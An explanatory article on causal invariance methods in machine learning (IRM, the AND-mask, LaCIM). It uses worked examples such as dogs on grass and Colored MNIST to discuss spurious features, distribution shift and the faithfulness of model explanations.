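# Latent causal invariant models and explanations that hold under distribution shift

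## Spurious features, changing environments and faithful explanations

A latent causal invariant model is a statistical model that predicts a label, such as "dog" or "cat", from a complex input such as a photograph. It assumes that a small number of hidden factors generate both the photograph and the label, and that only some of those factors cause the label. Training is meant to recover these causes and base predictions on them alone, in the hope that their link to the label will hold when other patterns in the data do not. Researchers proposed such models around 2020 as one way to address a common failure in machine learning, in which classifiers do well on data like their training data but badly on other data. The models are also relevant to explanation, since people who rely on a prediction may want to know what it is based on.

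Suppose a photographer takes 500 pictures of dogs, 450 on grass and 50 on snow, and 500 pictures of cats, 450 on snow and 50 on grass. The rule "grass means dog, snow means cat" classifies 900 of the 1,000 pictures correctly without using any features of the animal. A second photographer takes nine in ten dog pictures on snow and nine in ten cat pictures on grass. On those pictures, the rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, although dogs look the same as before. The figures are hypothetical, but the scene comes from Sun, Wu and colleagues' *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), which gave the approach its name.

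More training need not lead a classifier to rely on the animal instead. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all the training data, regardless of which photographer took which picture. If the animal's shape, sometimes blurred or half hidden, gives the right answer 85% of the time, then the background is the better feature. Using both does not help. Suppose a picture shows a dog-like shape on snow, and the two clues are independent given the label. The shape multiplies the odds of "dog" by 85/15 and the snow multiplies them by 10/90, for a combined factor of about 0.63, so the best guess in training is "cat". Whenever the clues conflict, the optimal classifier follows the background, so its accuracy also drops to 10% with the second photographer. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes the general point that a system that models the true process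 behind the data could have a higher training error than one that models spurious correlations.

Models trained on far more varied pictures have a milder form of the same weakness. In a test in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, recognized waterbirds 88.3% of the time against water and 70.1% of the time against land. Newer training methods do much better on that test, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) still describes such image encoders as sensitive to backgrounds, and warns of the medical equivalent, in which a classifier ties a disease to a particular scanner. However, a drop in accuracy can have other causes, so it does not by itself show what a model relied on. CounterAnimal, a photograph collection described in *SwordBench* (2026), compares animals in their usual surroundings with animals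 in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributed CLIP models' errors on it to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes, whereas earlier work had mainly attributed them to the background.

### Environments and shifts

Each photographer in the example is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital or a country can also be an environment, and many papers use the word "domain" instead. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) separates the environments in the training data from the much larger set in which someone may later use the model. For example, there may be data from ten countries but none from the others. Environments can also vary continuously. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses time as a continuous index, so each moment is in effect its own environment.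 A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is later used on.

No method can cope with every shift, as Cho (2024) shows in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*. Suppose the label y is 0 or 1, and p(y | x) is its probability given the input x in training. The test distribution has the same inputs but q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x). Anything that brings a model closer to p then takes it further from q, so the only way to avoid this harm is to learn nothing. In the photographs, this would mean that people had started calling dogs cats. The switch from grass to snow is a milder shift because it doesn't change the link between animal and label. Predicting well after a shift therefore depends on an assumption about which links stay the same.

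Grass is a spurious feature in this example: it predicts the label in some environments but does not cause it, and its link to the label can change. Data from several environments can expose such a feature. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) recounts an example with cows and camels in which grass appears in 80% of the cow pictures in one dataset and 90% in another, and grass is discarded because of this mismatch. Invariance means that a stated distribution is the same in every environment considered. For a feature of the input, the usual requirement is that the label be independent of the environment once the feature is known. This test can only expose a spurious feature if the feature's link to the label differs between the environments. If grass had appeared at the same 90% rate throughout the training data, it would have looked as stable as the shape of a dog.

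Discarding a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy. Cho gives the example of a bird detector for a forest, where a perched bird tends to appear with a branch near the bottom of the picture. If leaves hide most of the bird, the branch is real evidence that a bird is there, and a detector that ignores it will miss some birds. Indoors, where birds are in cages, the branch doesn't help. Whether the detector should use it depends on how sure we are that the detector will only be used in the forest.

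### Causes, confounders and interventions

A structural causal model is a way of writing down how each variable gets its value. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues' *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), every variable follows an assignment

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in a graph of arrows) and U_i for random noise, independent of the noise in the other variables. Four variables are enough for the photographs: the weather on the day (W), the background (B), the animal (A) and the label (Y). The arrows are

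W → B, W → A, A → Y.

The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. Suppose sunny and snowy days are equally common, the photographer takes one picture a day, and the background is always grass on sunny days and snow on snowy days. Dogs make up 90% of the animals photographed on sunny days and 10% on snowy days. Then P(Y = dog | B = grass) = 0.9, as in the first collection.

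An intervention replaces one assignment with a value chosen from outside and leaves the other assignments as they were. Suppose someone rolls out turf every day, whatever the weather. Causal notation for this is do(B = grass). The arrow from W to B disappears, but sunny and snowy days still alternate and bring the same animals as before, so

P(Y = dog | do(B = grass)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

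Seeing grass helped predict the label because grass indicated the weather. Adding grass doesn't change the label, but replacing a cat with a dog does.

The second photographer differs from the first only in the assignment for A, which now produces mostly cats on sunny days. This lowers P(Y = dog | B = grass) from 0.9 to 0.1, but the assignment for Y, which turns an animal into a label, stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give a similar example with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, and therefore different joint distributions of altitude and temperature. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude may be nearly the same in both, since the same physics produces it. Predicting altitude from temperature is not stable in this way. Under the general principle of independent causal mechanisms, the process that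 produces each variable from its causes is a separate module, and changing one module does not change the rest.

Bühlmann proves that if a change of environment neither acts directly on Y nor alters the function f_Y or the distribution of its noise, then the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. Once the direct causes are fixed, that distribution depends only on f_Y and the noise. The observation goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Inferring causes from invariance is harder, because the distribution of Y given other sets of variables may also be the same in every environment. Without many environments or further assumptions, the data will not identify the causal set.

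The assumption can also be false. If two hospitals diagnose a disease by different criteria, they may label the same disease differently, so even the true cause's relationship to the label varies between them.

### Why the causes have to be latent

Bühlmann's results concern variables that have already been measured and named, such as the activity of individual genes. The pixels of a photograph are not variables of this kind. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if a dog in the image moves slightly to the left, most of the numbers that described its ear now describe something else. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a stable link between label and input is therefore unlikely at the level of pixels, but possible for the variables that underlie them.

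There is also a conceptual objection. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) argues that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. It must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect separately, at least to some extent, but nobody can alter a shape in a picture without changing some pixels. The paper's own test case uses bars instead of animals. One hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar into an image and independently makes a certain behaviour in the viewer more likely. Another puts in a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but only the horizontal bar changes how often it occurs when painted into an image.

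Causal models of images therefore work with latent factors, unobserved variables that help generate the data. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes a function g that maps a few latent factors to many observed numbers, with each setting of the factors producing a different image. Sun and colleagues split the factors into a causal factor S, such as the animal's shape, and a non-causal factor Z, such as the scene. Z affects the image and is correlated with S but does not cause the label.

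Because these factors are unobserved, the data may not determine them. For example, two independent factors, one for the animal and one for the background, might follow the same normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and if g first undoes the rotation, it produces exactly the same pictures. The pictures alone therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones. But each rotated factor is half animal and half background, so a classifier built on either would depend partly on the background.

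Identifiability rules this out, because it means that the observed distributions determine the latent factors up to stated transformations. Some ambiguity always remains. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes recovering each factor, up to order and scale, from the weaker result of recovering whole blocks of factors. Recovering blocks is enough for the photographs, since ears and tails can be mixed together as long as neither is mixed with the grass. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, call it impossible to learn causal variables from pixels with observational data alone. Data from several environments can supply the missing information, but only if the model restricts what may change between them, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) stresses. Without an identifiability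 result, a latent variable is often just a way to help a neural network fit a complicated distribution, and Cho warns against assuming that it matches anything in the process that generated the data.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers often explain a classifier's output with a heat map over the image or with a rationale, which is a part of the input, such as a few words, that the model selects as the basis of its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim about the model that may be true or false. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the prediction depends on, and plausible if it picks out the features that a person would choose or that belong to the true causal process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility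 by comparing the explanation with parts of the input that human annotators have marked.

Two tests bear on faithfulness. Sufficiency is the degree to which a prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes. Necessity is the degree to which it changes when someone alters the explained part; removal tests for text call this comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the usual formulas. Let s(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class, and R the part of the input in the explanation. Then

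sufficiency score = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness score = s(x) − s(x without R).

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency score, since R alone ought to preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score.

Now take one picture of a dog on grass and two models. One uses only the background and gives "dog" a probability of 90%. The other uses only the animal and gives it 85%. Either model returns 50% when its feature is missing. With two possible heat maps for each model, all four combinations of faithful and plausible occur:

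| Model uses | Map highlights | Faithful | Plausible | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | grass | yes | no | 0 | 0.40 |
| grass | animal | no | yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| animal | animal | yes | yes | 0 | 0.35 |
| animal | grass | no | no | 0.35 | 0 |

When the model uses grass, the map that highlights the animal is the dangerous one, because anyone who sees it will conclude that the classifier has learned about dogs and will have no reason to expect it to fail in the snow. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but false explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The map that highlights the grass looks like a mistake, but it is the one that would let a developer find the fault.

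Asking people to rate explanations will not reveal this, because they would approve of the animal both times. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness for that reason, and they are wary even of evidence that explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

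The removal scores also have problems when a model uses more than one feature, because the results depend heavily on what replaces the removed part. The classifier that combines shape and background, with the odds given earlier, assigns 98% to "dog" for a dog on grass. It still assigns 85% when the grass is deleted and 90% when the dog is deleted, so neither part seems to matter much by comprehensiveness. But replacing the grass with snow lowers the probability of "dog" to 39%, which reverses the answer, while replacing the dog with a cat lowers it only to 61%.

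LIME explains a classifier's output by hiding regions of an image and recording how the output changes. In a well-known case, a LIME explanation suggested that a classifier had relied on the snow behind a husky. *LIMEtree* (2020) questions this conclusion because filling each hidden region with its average colour turns snow into an off-white mosaic that still resembles snow. Different measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

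### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a perfectly faithful map describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set out a chain from a phenomenon to a model that predicts it, and from the model to an explanation of the model. Reliability compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon, so perfect results on both would not show that the phenomenon works the way the model does. Suppose the first photographer photographed every dog on grass and every cat on snow. The background rule would always be right on those pictures, and the map of the grass would be entirely faithful, but it would still be absurd to conclude that grass makes an animal a dog. Oh and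 Jin allow that such a chain can suggest hypotheses, but support for them has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or interventions on the phenomenon.

A latent causal invariant model is designed to include some of that outside knowledge as assumptions about which factors cause the label and which links may change. If the assumptions are true and training recovers the causal factor, the model should use what actually produces the label, and a faithful explanation would also be plausible. Neither condition is easy to check. The factor that a network labels as causal may contain some background. Or the factor may be the right one, but the network may still use the grass in the picture to estimate it, since grass is good evidence of a dog in the training data.

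An explanation can remain faithful to a model after a shift that makes most of the model's predictions wrong. The map of the grass describes the background rule just as accurately on the second photographer's pictures, where the rule is wrong nine times out of ten. People who want an explanation that holds after a shift usually also want the model to keep predicting correctly in the new environment. Whether learning the stable cause delivers both correct predictions and faithful explanations is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between images, patient records and text.

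## Training for invariance on coloured digits

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) trains a classifier on several environments so that it relies only on features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. It appeared a year before Sun and colleagues' latent causal invariant model (LaCIM), and it does not model the hidden factors behind a picture. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues criticise the usual practice of shuffling data before dividing it into training and test sets. The makers of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, did this with samples from many writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it discards the information about which patterns held for every writer.

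Their first example uses three numbers instead of a picture. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², and

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1,

where σ² differs between environments. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, the best weight on X₂ is 0.91 or 0.95, so ordinary training relies almost entirely on an effect of Y. In a new environment where σ² is 0.1, the best weight on X₂ would be 0.09. A prediction from X₁ alone has the same best weight, 1, in every environment, but its training error is larger.

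### The objective and its penalty

IRM divides a classifier into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that, in every training environment e, no other final classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

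Without the condition, this would be ordinary training. The condition adds a second level of optimization, because checking Φ means finding the best final classifier w for each environment separately. Φ passes if the same w is best in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this requires the average label for given features, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in every environment. A Φ that keeps the grass fails if grass is stronger evidence of a dog in one environment than in another. A Φ that keeps no information about the input passes, and only the error term rules it out.

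The nested search is too hard to carry out with a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. The version that people use in practice, IRMv1, is to

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that stays at 1. The slope shows whether multiplying all the outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling would not reduce the error in any of them. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

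Keeping w at 1 prevents training from shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. A more obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and each environment's best classifier, fails. In the three-number example, it jumps at the point where the representation drops X₂, and it approaches zero as the representation's weight on X₂ grows.

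### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of digit pictures in which colour is an artificial spurious feature. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of these labels, so the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They coloured each picture red for final label 1 and green for final label 0, but swapped the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

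Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. A classifier that used only colour would score 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test, while one that ignored colour and recognised every digit would score 75% on both. As with the dogs on grass, the best guess in training follows the colour whenever colour and digit conflict.

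A small calculation shows how the penalty distinguishes colour from digit. Suppose the label and each clue are +1 or −1, the output is c times the clue, and the error is half the squared difference between output and label. For colour, the best c is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. A compromise of 0.7 has a slope of 0.07 in one and −0.07 in the other, so the penalty is above zero. For the digit, the best c is 0.5 in both environments, and the penalty is zero. The colour rule has a total error of 0.51 and the digit rule 0.75, but the squared slopes for colour add up to about 0.01, so the digit rule has the lower objective of the two once λ exceeds about 25.

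In the actual test, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Ordinary training on greyscale pictures, which cannot use colour at all, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. (Sun and colleagues tested LaCIM on an easier version of the task, so its accuracies are not comparable with these.)

IRM removed most, but not all, of the model's dependence on colour. The model's accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points from training to test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale model. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the relationship between the IRM model's output and the label still varied with the environment, especially for extreme outputs. A faithful explanation of the model would therefore sometimes have to mention colour, which IRM was meant to discard.

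The comparison also favoured IRM. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the IRM team chose arbitrary settings for ordinary training. For IRM, they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment. So 66.9% is what IRM can achieve with labelled data from the shifted environment already available.

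A method that kept the distribution of the features the same for each label, which is a different kind of invariance from IRM's, could in principle also solve Colored MNIST, because the digit shapes and label proportions do not change between environments. This method would fail if a new environment contained, say, many more sevens. Researchers have to choose which distribution to hold fixed, and some later methods are designed to make that choice from the data.

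### How many environments the method needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments can extend to all environments, but only in a linear setting. They assume that the input is a linear mixture of hidden variables, only some of which have a stable link to the label. If the input has d numbers and the representation has rank r (roughly, it keeps r independent combinations of them), the proof requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. A coloured digit of 14 by 14 pixels has 392 numbers, so a representation of rank 10 would need more than 420 environments. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Their experiment succeeded with two environments, and they left open which problems can be solved with so few.

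Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) gave a more precise answer in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* by assuming a specific latent model. Each label generates invariant features, which follow the same normal distribution in every environment, and d_e non-invariant features, whose means and variances can change. A function that loses no information combines the two sets of features into the input. They also assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than sampling error.

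If that function is linear, exact IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some representation that uses non-invariant features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so the invariant predictor does not minimise the objective.

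For example, suppose a background has two features. For dogs, their average values are (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in the other. For cats the signs are reversed, and the noise is the same throughout. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for dogs and −3 for cats in both environments. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition, and using it improves training accuracy. If the averages for dogs in a new environment are (−1, −2), their sum averages −3, which matched cats in training. Training data from that third environment would have shown that the sum is not stable.

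Colored MNIST has only one non-invariant feature, so its two environments are enough by this count. Backgrounds in real photographs vary in far more ways than most datasets have environments.

For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training and isn't. They drew a ball around the average background of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses everything, as ordinary training would. In a version of the theorem where all the non-invariant features have variance 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

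exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε sets the size of the balls. With 100 non-invariant features and ε = 2, this is about four in a million. The penalty is correspondingly tiny, and no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. But a test environment whose average background lies far enough from all the balls puts almost all its data outside them. If the background's link to the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 90% of the time.

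This result shows that a predictor can score nearly perfectly on the penalized objective without being invariant, but it doesn't show that training a network will produce such a predictor. It also requires the test environment to be unlike the training environments, which is the case IRM was meant for. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their results to several proposed replacements for IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments.

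### When the penalty misses the colour

A model can still depend on colour even when its penalty is exactly zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, whose input is only the digit's class and the colour. The digit now disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The table gives each objective's output when the digit indicates label +1, and its error (half the squared difference, as before) in the test environment.

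| Objective | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if colour disagrees | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact two-level IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Penalized IRM, λ without limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The penalized version relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and more so as λ increases. This happens because its penalty depends only on whether rescaling all outputs together would reduce the loss. In both training environments, the output is slightly too high when the clues agree and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the slope of the loss with respect to scale. The exact objective rules out this solution because a free final classifier could correct each output separately.

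Adding training environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. However, for this measure of error, the failure occurs only when the label noise is below about 15% (or above 85%), so the original Colored MNIST, with 25% noise, avoids it. All three models in the table also make the same yes-or-no predictions, so they would be equally accurate at test. Colour affects only their confidence. When the researchers trained neural networks on pictures with these proportions, IRM lost its advantage over ordinary training, and the two had about the same test error.

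Sampling error is a separate difficulty. If the true label noise is 25% in each of three environments but the sampled rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, only a constant output satisfies the strict version of the rescaling condition. A moderate λ allows for such differences, but as λ rises, the solution abruptly collapses to the constant. There was no principled way to choose λ in advance.

### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

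The choice of λ and other settings turned out to matter a great deal in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM with ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets. Both had also worked on IRM. They gave every method the same search over 20 random settings, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in all. For each method they chose the settings in three ways, with these average accuracies in per cent:

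| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All datasets, ordinary | All datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of every training environment | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| One whole training environment at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Part of the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM has a large advantage on the coloured digits only when data from the test environment is used to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, because the problem assumes that such data is unavailable. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments puts IRM at a disadvantage, because a network that uses colour scores higher there. These figures average over tests on each of the three environments in turn, so they are not comparable with IRM's original 66.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude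 that a method for this problem is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

In the other six datasets, a new environment changes what the pictures look like, for instance from photographs to cartoons, but probably not how a picture relates to its label. The averages over all seven datasets therefore mainly test whether IRM helps with unfamiliar pictures in general, which it did not. They are weaker evidence about whether it helps when a spurious feature reverses.

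Ordinary training also performed better in this study than in earlier ones, partly because of a larger network and random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping them, altering their colours and sometimes turning them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features. Someone who already suspects that colour is spurious can use them to make a network ignore it without data from separate environments, whereas IRM is supposed to find spurious features that nobody has named.

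### Results from 2026

Recent experiments on text are more favourable to IRM when the environments differ in the right way. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) introduced spurious correlations into book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one set-up, they inserted a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. In another, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the last, they selected which texts to keep so that an existing feature correlated with the label.

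When the spurious link reversed, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and set-up, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With the inserted words, test accuracy on the book reviews was 67.2% for IRM and 11.7% for ordinary training. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training. Even a small difference between the two training environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the spurious feature, but when the environments did not differ, it behaved like ordinary training.

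They also used a naturally occurring association between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of the people in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%, but its accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was only 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

Film actors' names in reviews were harder to handle. In the training data, "Morgan Freeman" usually appeared in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" in negative ones. With λ = 100, IRM's accuracy on reviews with a misleading name was 67.1%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on reviews without added names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Grunenwald and colleagues note that such names may already carry associations from the language model's earlier training.

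These experiments answer some of the earlier doubts, but under restricted conditions. The researchers built the training environments so that the spurious link varied between them, and trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. That leaves much less room for the kind of nonlinear solution that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Other researchers have applied IRM's constraint to choosing rationales in text.

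Lopez-Paz returned to IRM in December 2026, in *Against All Likelihood*, and acknowledged that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training. He attributes this to the difficulty of the two-level problem, which forced researchers to use approximations, and to how little information a yes-or-no label contains about the mechanism that produced it. He still defends the principle that a true relationship should hold across environments.

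### Keeping only the updates that environments share

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) aims for invariance by changing how training combines the data instead of adding a penalty. A network learns from gradients, which specify how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all examples, and the average can preserve a pattern found in only some examples.

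The paper gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows drawn over the solutions, and the other has the answers written in by hand. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows or reading the handwriting, without learning any chess. Suppose a network has one weight for arrows, one for handwriting and one for the position of the pieces. The gradients from the first book would change these weights by (4, 0, 1), and those from the second by (0, 4, 1). The average change is (2, 2, 1), so the network learns both shortcuts faster than it learns chess. Averaging acts like a logical OR because it keeps a pattern that appears in either book.

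The AND-mask keeps a component of the average only if enough environments agree on its sign. With d environments, it keeps a component if

|number of positive signs − number of negative signs| ≥ τ · d,

and sets it to zero otherwise. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, both books must agree, and the update becomes (0, 0, 1). With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must have the same sign if none of the gradients is zero. Real networks rarely have a separate weight for each pattern, so the separation will usually be less clean. If the gradients are pure noise, however, the mask shrinks the expected squared size of the update exponentially as the number of environments grows, while averaging shrinks it only in proportion to that number.

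The word "explanation" in the title means a hypothesis about the data, such as a setting of the network's weights, that fits every environment. This usage comes from the physicist David Deutsch's remark that good explanations are hard to vary. Learning chess is an explanation of both books in this sense, but it does not show why the network chose a particular move. The mask does not show this either, so a network trained with it could still need a heat map or a rationale, which might itself be unfaithful.

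In the main experiment, the true class depended on position along two intertwined spirals, which are hard to learn. Extra inputs provided easy shortcuts that differed between environments and were random at test time. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. IRM and several standard ways of preventing a network from memorizing its data did not.

The researchers also tried the mask on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating each photograph as its own environment. With random labels, ordinary training memorized the whole set, but raising the mask's threshold slightly was enough to prevent this. With the correct labels, both methods did well on new pictures. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the network trained with the mask predicted the right class for most of the mislabelled pictures. On CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated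 levels, the researchers trained a network on 64 levels to imitate a skilled player. A variant of the mask reduced its error on new levels in a comparison of the ten best runs for each method.

The paper describes the AND-mask as unlikely to be practical for every application, and the coloured digits suggest one reason. Colour agrees with the label in both training environments, so at first both gradients increase its weight. In the earlier calculation with colour alone, the gradients start to conflict only when the weight passes 0.6, the best value in the first environment. The mask would stop the weight there instead of reducing it to zero. The mask works best on shortcuts that are missing or reversed in some environments, while IRM's penalty can also respond to a shortcut that differs only in strength between environments.

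## The Latent Causal Invariance Model and what it can identify

LaCIM uses a causal graph with hidden factors to describe how the data were generated, and derives from it which distributions should stay the same across environments. IRM and the AND-mask look for stable features without such a description. The full version of LaCIM appeared in 2021 in Sun, Wu and colleagues' *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which data from several environments determine the hidden factors. The theorem allows the function that turns the factors into an image to be nonlinear, whereas IRM's guarantee covers only linear functions.

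### The graph, arrow by arrow

With X for the input and Y for the label, the arrows are

S → X, Z → X, S → Y,

C → S, C → Z,

D → C, D → S, D → Z.

As before, S is the causal factor, such as the animal's shape, and Z is the non-causal factor, such as the scene. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2021), justify the arrows to X and Y in a closely related model by imagining interventions on a photographer's work. Breaking a sensor in the camera changes the picture, X, but not the label the photographer writes down, Y. Distracting the photographer may change the label but not the picture, so there is no arrow between X and Y. Changing the object's shape would change both the picture and the label, while changing the background would change only the picture, because a desk moved to a bedroom would still be labelled a desk.

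This argument depends on when someone records the label. Sun and colleagues consider cases where the input and the label arise together, as when a clinician notes a patient's disease status during an ultrasound scan. In many image collections, people add the labels later and see only the picture. A broken sensor could then change the label, so the graph would need an arrow from the input X to the label Y. Other researchers draw the arrow from the label to the input.

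S and Z are correlated although neither causes the other. In LaCIM, the correlation comes from a hidden confounder C, such as the time and weather when the photographer took the picture. D stands for whatever distinguishes one environment from another, such as the photographer's habits. Training requires knowing which environment each picture came from, but it does not require measuring C or D.

Suppose a photographer takes pictures of dogs and cats on grass or snow. On sunny days, 90% of the animals are dogs and 90% of the backgrounds are grass. On snowy days, both figures are 10%. Animal and background are independent on days with the same weather. If half the days are sunny, dogs appear in 82% of the pictures with grass and 18% of those with snow. A second photographer goes out only on sunny days and gets dogs in 90% of the pictures whatever the background, so the correlation disappears.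 In this case the change of photographer, D, acts through the weather, C. A third photographer goes out in both kinds of weather but finds mostly cats on sunny days and mostly dogs on snowy days, which reverses the original figures to 18% and 82%. Here D acts directly on the animal, S.

### Which distributions stay the same

The graph implies that the data in environment e have the distribution

p^e(x, y) = ∫∫ p(x | s, z) p(y | s) p^e(s, z) ds dz,

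p^e(s, z) = Σ_c p^e(c) p^e(s | c) p^e(z | c).

Only p^e(s, z) depends on e, because D is an input to the functions for C, S and Z but not to those for X and Y. Bühlmann's argument about direct causes therefore applies to X given S and Z, and to Y given S. Sun and colleagues call the stability of p(y | s) causal invariance and that of p(x | s, z) generative invariance.

The paper defends generative invariance on the grounds that physical laws govern how shape, light and viewpoint produce an image. But the invariance follows from leaving out the arrows D → X and D → Y, so it is only as reliable as that choice. If a new photographer uses a different lens, the same animal in the same scene produces a different picture, which the model can accommodate only if Z includes the lens.

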